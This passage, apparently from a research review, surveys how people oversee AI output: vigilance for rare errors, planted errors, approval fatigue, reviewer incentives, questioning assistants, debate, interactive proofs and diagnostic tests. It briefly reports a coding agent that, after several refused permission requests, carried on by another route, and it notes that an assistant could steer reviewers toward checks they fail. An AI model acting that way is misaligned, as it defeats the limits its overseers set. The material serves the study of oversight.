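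Some misses have other causes. Observers who are used to pressing the "nothing there" key sometimes press it before they can stop themselves, and they can catch these mistakes if the task lets them correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for common or rare targets, and concluded that drifting attention accounts for most of the misses when targets are rare. If they are right, a reviewer can have a document open for ten minutes but pay attention to it for only part of that time.

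When targets are rare, people can miss more of them, but in some experiments they instead broaden what they count as a target. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which of these happens. An overseer whose assistant has become very accurate could start missing more of its errors, or could start sending work back for faults that would once have seemed trivial.

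Researchers have tried many ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. The table shows results for several of them, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) collects from earlier work.

| What researchers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they could answer | The effect persisted |
| Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at | The search was no more thorough and the effect was no smaller |
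| Showing half of the items at a time | The effect persisted |
| Recording people on video | People found more targets overall, but the effect was no smaller |
| Having two people search | Results differed between studies |
| Asking which item most resembled the target | The effect disappeared, but returned when people also had to decide whether that item was a target |
| Adding a burst of frequent targets, with feedback | People found more of the rare targets |

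The easiest remedy an organisation could impose on people who review AI output is a compulsory delay, such as disabling the "approve" button for two minutes. Delay didn't remove the effect in the laboratory, and the eye-tracking results on code also suggest that people given more time don't necessarily read differently. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds two remedies that helped. False feedback would be difficult to use at work, because reviewers need to know how they are really doing.

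All of these experiments used images, and their results may not fully apply to text. Anyone who looks straight at a T among Ls will spot it, but a reader can look straight at a plausible false figure and miss it. It is also unclear what "rare" would mean to a reader. If every report from the assistant is like the one with two false claims out of 40, only 5% of claims are wrong, but every report contains an error. The reader's vigilance might depend on either rate. The tendency to look less hard for things that seldom turn up probably does carry over to text, because it appears in many other tasks, including driving, but the size of the effect may be very different.

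### Planted errors

The one remedy in the table that clearly worked was adding targets to make them more common. Becker and colleagues tested it on 102 students who looked for a T among Ls in displays of 12 letters. One block had 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Another had 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 extra ones, and after each extra display the screen showed whether there had been a T and where. For half of the students, the extra displays came in a burst halfway through the block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, they were scattered through the block, and all the extra displays contained a T.

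Both arrangements led students to find more of the real targets, with no clear difference between the two. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Students also took slightly longer to decide that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images with known answers did not increase the share of cancers found compared with having two people screen each image.

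Planted errors seem to help mostly with errors of the same sort, which is their main drawback. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more they improved at finding it. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people's eyes went more readily to letters that resembled the planted ones, but that they did not inspect more letters overall. A fourth suggested that the benefit came from the impression that such targets were common, not from feedback alone.

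An overseer who regularly sees planted swapped digits may become good at finding swapped digits but no better at noticing a missing caveat. The planted errors don't have to match real ones exactly, since Wolfe's participants benefited from planted guns and knives that differed from the real ones. But the person choosing what to plant has to know what real errors look like, so planting errors helps least with those nobody has thought of.

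Planting errors also takes up some of the overseer's time. In the scattered version, the extra displays raised the share that contained a target from 10% to 25%. If an assistant makes an error in 1% of its reports, reaching 25% would require adding 32 faulty reports for every 100 real ones, and the overseer would have to read those too. Planting errors inside real reports avoids the extra reading, but then someone has to record each planted error and remove any that the overseer misses, so that they don't remain in accepted work.

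Airports already plant fake threats for screeners to find. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener about it once they have spotted it. Authorities use it mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and in the United States a screener whose monthly results fall below a standard has to retrain. Measurement may also be the best reason to plant errors in AI output. Without planted errors, it is hard to know what share of errors an overseer catches, because nobody sees the ones they miss. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate, though. If an overseer catches 15 out of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The estimate also applies only to errors as easy to find as the planted ones.

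### Long sessions and requests for approval

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period. In the classic experiments, the signals were brief, and a person who looked away missed them for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in front of the expert until they choose to move on. A document does too, so a reader whose attention lapses can go back, if they notice the lapse. Watching an agent work in real time is closer to the classic experiments.

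Checking itself also seems tiring. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared working without AI to using the same model through editor suggestions, a chat, or structured prompts. AI made people faster and more accurate and lowered their immediate workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and part of the increase was associated with what the researchers call verification load, which they calculated from failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches.

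The index is useful because it is based on behaviour rather than on people's own reports of how hard they are working. It is less certain that the index measures verification, because people also pause and rewrite when a task is difficult, and difficulty could cause both the pauses and the fatigue. The experiment covered a single session with a small follow-up the next day, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who reviews AI-written code all week.

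*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload for code of every size and for people at every level of experience. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since people in this experiment were trying to understand code, which is closer to overseeing than writing code is. The proposed explanation for the added workload is that people still have to understand the code and must also compare the AI's account with their own. Participants who knew Java well read more efficiently when they worked alone, but the AI increased their workload as much as it did for other participants. An overseer who opens a chat window to make reading easier may therefore tire sooner without noticing.

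Approving an agent's actions splits the overseer's time even more, because many agents ask permission each time they run a command or change a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Since all the reports are of problems, they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

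People often gave permission requests little thought long before there were agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when these looked familiar. With agents, a request may also lack the information needed to judge it. Reading a customer file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other could be leaking the file, and an overseer can miss this even after reading every request carefully.

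A long series of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the overseer is satisfied. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent, either. After one person turned down several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the person could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

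The obvious remedy is to ask less often. An agent can run in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can reach, and act there without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut the number of requests from its coding agent by 84%, which would reduce 200 requests in a session to 32. People probably read the remaining requests more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that. Protection against the actions the agent now takes without asking depends on whether someone set up the sandbox correctly.

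Other ways of reducing requests also have drawbacks. If the overseer permanently allows an action, the permission extends to cases they never considered. Approving a plan instead of each step works as long as the agent follows the plan. A system could interrupt only when an action looks risky, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that approach only in academic work. Many companies have a second model review the requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, notes that this is often the only alternative offered and that users may have little or no control over it.

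Shorter sessions are a reasonable idea, but there is less evidence for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It proposes enforced breaks, shifts and planted errors, but does not test them. If mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets, breaks might help more than a longer time limit. Nobody can yet say how long a session of reviewing AI output should last.

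### Paying someone to check work that is nearly always right

A reviewer who is rested and able to find errors may still decide not to look very hard. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that this problem gets worse as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI's output is almost always correct, checking it almost never changes anything. An employer who can't see the reviewer's effort, and pays for correct results, therefore has to pay more as the AI improves to make careful checking worth the reviewer's while.

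For example, suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and always finds the error if there is one. The employer pays a bonus for each correct output. If the assistant errs with probability *p*, checking raises the chance of the bonus by *p*, so the reviewer will check only if *p* times the bonus is at least $1.

| Assistant's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output |
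|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

Nearly every output is correct anyway, so the employer pays this bonus nearly every time to get a dollar's worth of effort.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more elaborate schemes don't avoid the problem if pay depends only on which final outputs are correct. The average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It grows at least in proportion to 1/*p* when pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and reviewers care only about their average earnings, and may grow more slowly under other payment rules. Randomly checking the reviewer's ordinary work doesn't help, because the assistant's errors are just as rare in the sample.

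They again propose planting errors, this time with a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, a full check is worth 5% of $20, or $1, to the reviewer. This is just enough, whatever the assistant's own error rate. The employer pays about $1 per output on average, plus the cost of making the planted errors. The reviewer must not be able to recognise these without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes from the assistant's past work.

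They tested the scheme on data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins, and found that it could cut the budget for an equally precise estimate by about 80% and 70% respectively. But the reviewers were simulated, and worked exactly as hard as the model predicted. No one has tested whether planted errors would affect real people's motivation in this way. Becker and colleagues showed an effect on perception rather than motivation, in students who got no bonus for finding a letter.

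The proof is also limited to pay that depends on whether the final output is correct. It doesn't cover a reward for each genuine error the reviewer corrects. With an error rate of 0.1%, a $1,000 reward would make checking worthwhile and cost the employer an average of only $1 per output. But the reviewer would have to go through a thousand outputs, on average, for each payment, and few people would accept earning a living that way. The model also rules out negative payments, such as fines for missed errors, and leaves out the fear of being blamed or fired. Wharton believes professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

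Some evidence from people points the same way. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters assessed résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it. This doesn't show that pay was the reason. The recruiters with the better AI may have trusted it, become bored, or judged correctly that it needed less checking.

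When errors become rare enough, less checking is the right choice for everyone. The paradox is worrying when an error would do great harm to the organisation or the public but little to the reviewer. Bastani and Cachon's argument implies that an organisation in that position might sensibly delay adopting a better AI, accept the occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It would do better with an AI that fails in predictable places, so that reviewers know when their effort is likely to matter.

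It could also make checking easier. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. In the example above, if a better display of the evidence halved the cost of the effort per check, to 50 cents, the bonus needed would halve at every error rate, for example from $100 to $50 when the assistant errs 1% of the time.

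## What does questioning the assistant add?

Overseers can question the assistant to speed up inspection, or for other reasons. Each question takes seconds to type, but some answers are much more useful than others. Suppose one of the 40 claims in the report is that a company's revenue grew by 12%. The overseer might ask "Are you sure?", which gets only the assistant's word. They might ask for the growth rate again in a new conversation, where the assistant can't see its earlier answer, to find out whether it contradicts itself. Or they might ask which page of the accounts the figure comes from, so they can verify it faster.

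### What an answer is worth

An answer is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is false after an answer are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(this answer if the claim is false) / P(this answer if the claim is true).

Each claim in the report has a 5% chance of being false. If the assistant stands by 98% of its true claims and 98% of its false ones when asked, its answer doesn't change that chance, however confident it sounds.

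The table compares this case with two others. All the rates are invented.

| Question | Reassuring answer if the claim is true | Reassuring answer if the claim is false | Chance the claim is false after a reassuring answer | Chance the claim is false after a worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", when the assistant nearly always says yes | 98% | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| "Are you sure?", when the assistant sometimes admits errors | 98% | 80% | 4.1% | 34% |
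| The same question in a new conversation | 95% | 40% | 2.2% | 39% |

Even in the better cases, reassurance changes the odds much less than a retraction or a contradiction does. If an assistant gives way to any challenge, its retractions are worthless too. The overseer can get some idea of whether it does this by challenging a few claims they have already verified. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a review that found no reliable evidence that models can correct their own answers on general tasks without outside feedback. A general request to "check the code" has much the same weakness.

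Getting the same answer in separate conversations is better evidence than the assistant saying "yes, I'm sure", but an assistant that misread a table may misread it the same way each time. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Zhang and colleagues point to research in which models' explanations did not reflect how they had reached their answers, so only the parts of an explanation that the overseer can test are useful.

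A page reference is different because the overseer doesn't have to trust it and can open the page to see whether it's right. After 20 minutes of reading, the overseer with an hour has 40 minutes left, enough to verify eight claims at five minutes each. Suppose they spend two of those minutes asking for a page reference for every claim, and this cuts each check to two minutes. They can then verify 19 claims, and the average number of false claims they find rises from 0.4 to 0.95. A line number or a small test case can shorten checks of code in the same way. The remaining danger is that the assistant cites a source that supports its claim when better sources don't.

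### How auditors treat inquiry

Financial auditors routinely question people who have a stake in the answer, a practice they call inquiry. Under *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US public companies, asking company staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts.

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the UK edition of the international standard on evidence, makes the same distinction as the calculation above. Inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but inquiry alone ordinarily isn't enough to show there is none. Both standards also give general rules about which evidence is more reliable. The last column of the table below adds rough equivalents for overseeing an AI assistant.

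| More reliable | Less reliable | Equivalent for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company | Evidence from inside the company only | A regulator's figures, compared with the assistant's summary |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly, such as by asking | Running the code, compared with asking whether it runs |
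| Written records (in the international standard) | Spoken accounts | A log from the time, compared with the assistant's later account |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | The source itself, compared with a quotation the assistant pasted |

Auditors can also recalculate a figure or repeat a company procedure themselves, which the standards call reperformance. Neither standard gives reperformance a fixed rank, but it is direct evidence, so it ranks above asking someone whether they followed the procedure.

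According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. An overseer who asks the assistant "Are you sure?" five times is collecting more of the same weak evidence. When two pieces of evidence conflict, an auditor has to resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. An overseer who catches the assistant in a contradiction should likewise consider whether the claims they haven't questioned are reliable.

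These rules come from professional judgement, not experiments on error rates, and the FRC warns of important exceptions, such as an independent source that doesn't know the subject. The international rules are also changing. According to the *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper from the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, the August 2026 draft would require auditors to evaluate whether information is reliable, not just consider it. The draft would also bar them from favouring evidence that confirms what the company says. The *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) from the IAASB, the international board that writes the standards, schedules the final versions for late 2027.

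### One adviser or two

Researchers have tested two kinds of longer exchange, called consultancy and debate. In consultancy, one model or person argues for an answer and responds to a judge's questions. In debate, two argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Researchers hope that a debater will point out a flaw the judge would have missed, so the judge needs to examine only the disputed point.

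In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using people as advisers and judges on hard reading-comprehension questions. The advisers had the passage, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate.

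These results were encouraging, but the conditions were unusual. An overseer who can open the passage might do better to read it. The quotations also gave the judges some evidence that the advisers had not written. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score only 50%. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

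An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it thinks is right, and is usually correct on the tasks people give it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement, called open consultancy, using language models weaker than the assistant as judges. Adding an opponent to create a debate did not consistently improve the judges' overall accuracy. Debate made judges more accurate when the assistant had chosen the wrong answer, but less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

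Two methods with equal overall accuracy can therefore still differ in a way that matters to an overseer. In a hypothetical case, an assistant is right 75% of the time. With consultancy, the judge is right on 95% of the questions the assistant gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. With debate, the figures are 88% and 50%. Overall accuracy is about 79% either way, but debate reduces misses (wrong answers the judge accepts) from 17.5% of all questions to 12.5%, and raises false alarms (right answers the judge rejects) from about 4% to 9%. If misses do much more harm than false alarms, debate is the better choice.

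### People questioning an assistant that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It starts from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

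When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data, they found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This doesn't show that asking the model more did harm, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. People may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. If they mainly filled gaps in the model's knowledge, the advantage should shrink as models' knowledge grows.

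In the first new experiment, 192 people each received four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question a GPT-3.5 model but not look anything up. The instructions recommended asking about specific facts, and resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model, because it tended not to contradict itself within a conversation. Half the participants also saw AI-written arguments for both answers before they started. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

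People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so people would have done better to accept all its answers. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. But the reported accuracy implies that people missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly.

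In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from what they learned by asking in different ways. The other 12 had various explanations, including people who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Questioning therefore exposed or corrected the model's error in about one case in five. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently, and training that makes wrong answers persuasive would make it harder still.

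Seeing arguments for both sides made people less inclined to follow the model. They were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Some people were offered a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model worked when another AI imitated it, but this made no clear difference either.

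The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancer estimated the probability of each answer, read a GPT-4 answer with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. Another ten people researched the questions without AI.

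| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 answer | 75% |
| Read the GPT-4 answer, then research | 74% |
| Read the GPT-4 answer and its list of research questions, then research | 73% |
| Research without AI | 73% |

People who each spent sixteen hours on research did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers. They became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms several of them may start to trust the conclusion without testing the step that is wrong. Writing down an estimate before seeing the answer is often suggested as a way to avoid this bias, but it did not prevent it here.

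The research questions may have failed to help because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had 39 people, different instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others, while two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better. But the top two scores show that someone good at online research could settle most of these questions, so the 74% was not a limit set by the questions.

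Both experiments used models that are now several generations old and questions that most participants knew little about. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with a modern frontier model in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges using open consultancy.

### Explanations and retrieved evidence

An assistant can also search for evidence and show the overseer what it found, its own conclusion, or both. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared these options by giving people claims to check with passages from a search, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. Explanations made people faster, but people accepted explanations that were convincingly wrong. Passages from a search did not cause this problem. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct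 answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. People working alone averaged 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%.

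Jain and colleagues ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They gave people the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. People were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

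They then tested ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the rest of the procedure was unchanged, people must have been right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

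An AI that judges a set of sentences worse than people do can still help people judge them, as long as it doesn't show them its judgement. Its search may find the right page even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it. But the overseer depends on the AI to choose what to show, so a search that misses the crucial source could mislead them even if the AI explains nothing.

The evidence also stopped helping as people became better at the task, and forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm. An organisation that tests a review tool on new staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

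Showing alternatives without arguments has given mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose 17.4 percentage points over the baseline when the AI was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, seeing both sides helped mainly when the AI was wrong, but the comparison group could already question the AI and tended to follow it. Whether a second answer helps probably depends on what the overseer would otherwise rely on.

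### A few questions instead of much reading

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a much more powerful prover, and a few answers can be strong evidence even if the prover is dishonest. For example, suppose a colour-blind person holds two pens that look identical to them, and a friend says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the pens behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether the pens were swapped.

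If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, the friend has to guess and will be right half the time. Each correct answer halves the odds that the claim is false, and a friend who was lying would get ten correct answers in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. The colour-blind person only needs a question that the friend can't answer reliably unless the claim is true. They don't need to see the colours or hear how the friend tells them apart.

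An overseer can check some calculations without repeating them or questioning the assistant. Suppose the assistant claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. Repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the overseer picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for at least half of the possible choices of *r*, so five checks have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error.

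The check works because a single wrong entry in *C* affects at least half of the possible tests. A false claim in an ordinary report doesn't affect that many of the questions an overseer could ask. For example, asking about revenue won't expose an invented court case on another page. A few questions can replace a lot of reading only when an error would affect the answers to many possible questions.

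Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to a person questioning an AI. Their main example is a conference organiser whose assistant claims that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, they pick a requirement at random, ask the assistant for the relevant entries, and compare these with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it only after a long run of passes.

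With *J* requirements, a schedule that has a conflict fails a properly executed random check with probability at least 1/*J*. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the chance that a bad schedule passes one check is at most 1 − *c*/*J*, and the chance that it passes *n* checks is at most

(1 − *c*/*J*)ⁿ.

For 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, it takes 332 random checks to bring the chance of missing a single conflict below 5%. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that a budget of 20 rounds would be far too small. Checking every requirement once would take less than a third as many checks and would catch a single conflict 90% of the time.

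Extra checks also create more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the assistant always supplies what the organiser needs, the proof guarantees that a good schedule passes *n* checks with probability at least *c*ⁿ, where *c* is the reliability of each check. For 20 checks at 90% reliability, that minimum is about 12%. The actual probability could be higher because some mistakes would still let the schedule pass, but a long review needs checks that people almost never get wrong.

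### What the person must be able to do

The guarantee against accepting a false claim holds even if the assistant is dishonest, but it depends heavily on the human's checks. The claim must be either true or false and must stay fixed, so a corrected schedule needs a new review. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the assistant replies. Questions that only clarify may help the organiser decide where to look next, but they don't count as evidence for accepting the claim.

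The person must also carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability. This has to hold throughout the review, including when they are tired and when the assistant gives an accurate but confusing answer. An average success rate from a group of reviewers isn't enough, because an assistant might steer the conversation towards the cases people get wrong. No one has measured such a probability for people questioning an AI.

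Overseers can follow up on suspicions and keep the guarantee if they also ask enough random questions. If they decide in advance that each round has a 50% chance of being a random check from the full list, each pass counts for about half as much evidence. They can use the other rounds to follow up on anything in the conversation.

Splitting a long check into small ones can also help when the long one is hard to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying the matrices in full with doing five of Freivalds' checks, which take the same total effort. Under their assumptions, the full multiplication could let a wrong product through 6.2% of the time, because the person might make a mistake, while the five short checks keep this to 3.3%. But they chose the difficulty figures themselves, and if the full multiplication were half as difficult as they assumed, it would also meet their 5%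 target. In an earlier experiment they cite, where each judge saw only one step of an argument, the judges disagreed widely about individual steps and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues simulated models questioning other models, without human participants. One model gave an answer, and another could challenge, accept or reject it. The questioning model used its own judgement and ran none of the prescribed checks. The table shows how often the questioning model accepted an initial answer that the first model never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

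| Answering model and questioning model | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 73.5% |

When Haiku accepted an answer to a science question, the odds that the answer was wrong fell to less than a quarter of what they had been. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini's acceptance on the same test still halved the odds that an answer was wrong. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to test the harder answers and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A person who questions an assistant about an unfamiliar subject could easily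 do the same.

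## What makes a check reveal an error?

A check can take an overseer's time without any chance of exposing the error. A diagnostic check is one whose result would differ if the suspected error were present. A generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the assistant to look over its code, is one an overseer could run on almost any work without thinking about how that work might be wrong.

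*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from billing software. An AI agent had to write a function that adds up a member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds as well. The code still gives the right answer for the example supplied with the task. Testing it on a $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge doesn't reveal the fault, because correct and faulty code both return $50. Testing it on a $50 charge and a $50 refund does, because correct code returns zero and the faulty code returns $50. A $20 refund would also work, but a refund equal to the charge makes the result easier to interpret, because the member should obviously owe nothing.

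A check can reveal only certain errors. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the function contains a fault: 4% that it is in the refund handling and 6% that it is somewhere else. If the supplied example would pass with or without a fault, passing it leaves the chance at 10%. Passing the refund test rules out a refund fault and reduces the chance of any fault to 6/96, or about 6%. Running the refund test ten more times would not reduce it further.

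### From checking to repair

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six short functions, and could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and failed the checks supplied with the task in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the checks. Code had to pass the supplied checks before participants could hand it in, but participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

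The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect cases and traced how far each participant got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
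| Repaired it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without going through all these stages, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. That makes 28 repairs out of 71, or 39%.

Of the 43 failures, 23 came after only generic checking and six after no extra checking. In five more, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, the evidence was on the screen but they did not realise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants who examined a risk specific to the task repaired the defect in 26 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of the other 31. Skill may explain part of that gap, because good programmers are probably better at both choosing tests and making repairs. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although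 there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The defects also varied a great deal in difficulty.

| Task | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merges classes that only touch | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend several classes | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
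| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed | The first reading listed is not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first request listed | An earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats upper and lower case as different | The same tag appears in both cases | 6 of 12 |
| Add up a member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge with an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

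Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on cases where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The repair itself takes time, so the difference in checking time was smaller. Spending longer was not enough to find a defect. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the overlapping classes, which only one of them repaired, and 6.1 minutes on the bill, which nine repaired. They spent a larger share of the time without typing in successful cases (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or working out what to test.

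### Confidence after a miss

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect, so an organisation will learn little about what reviewers missed by asking how confident they are. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably indicate failures either.

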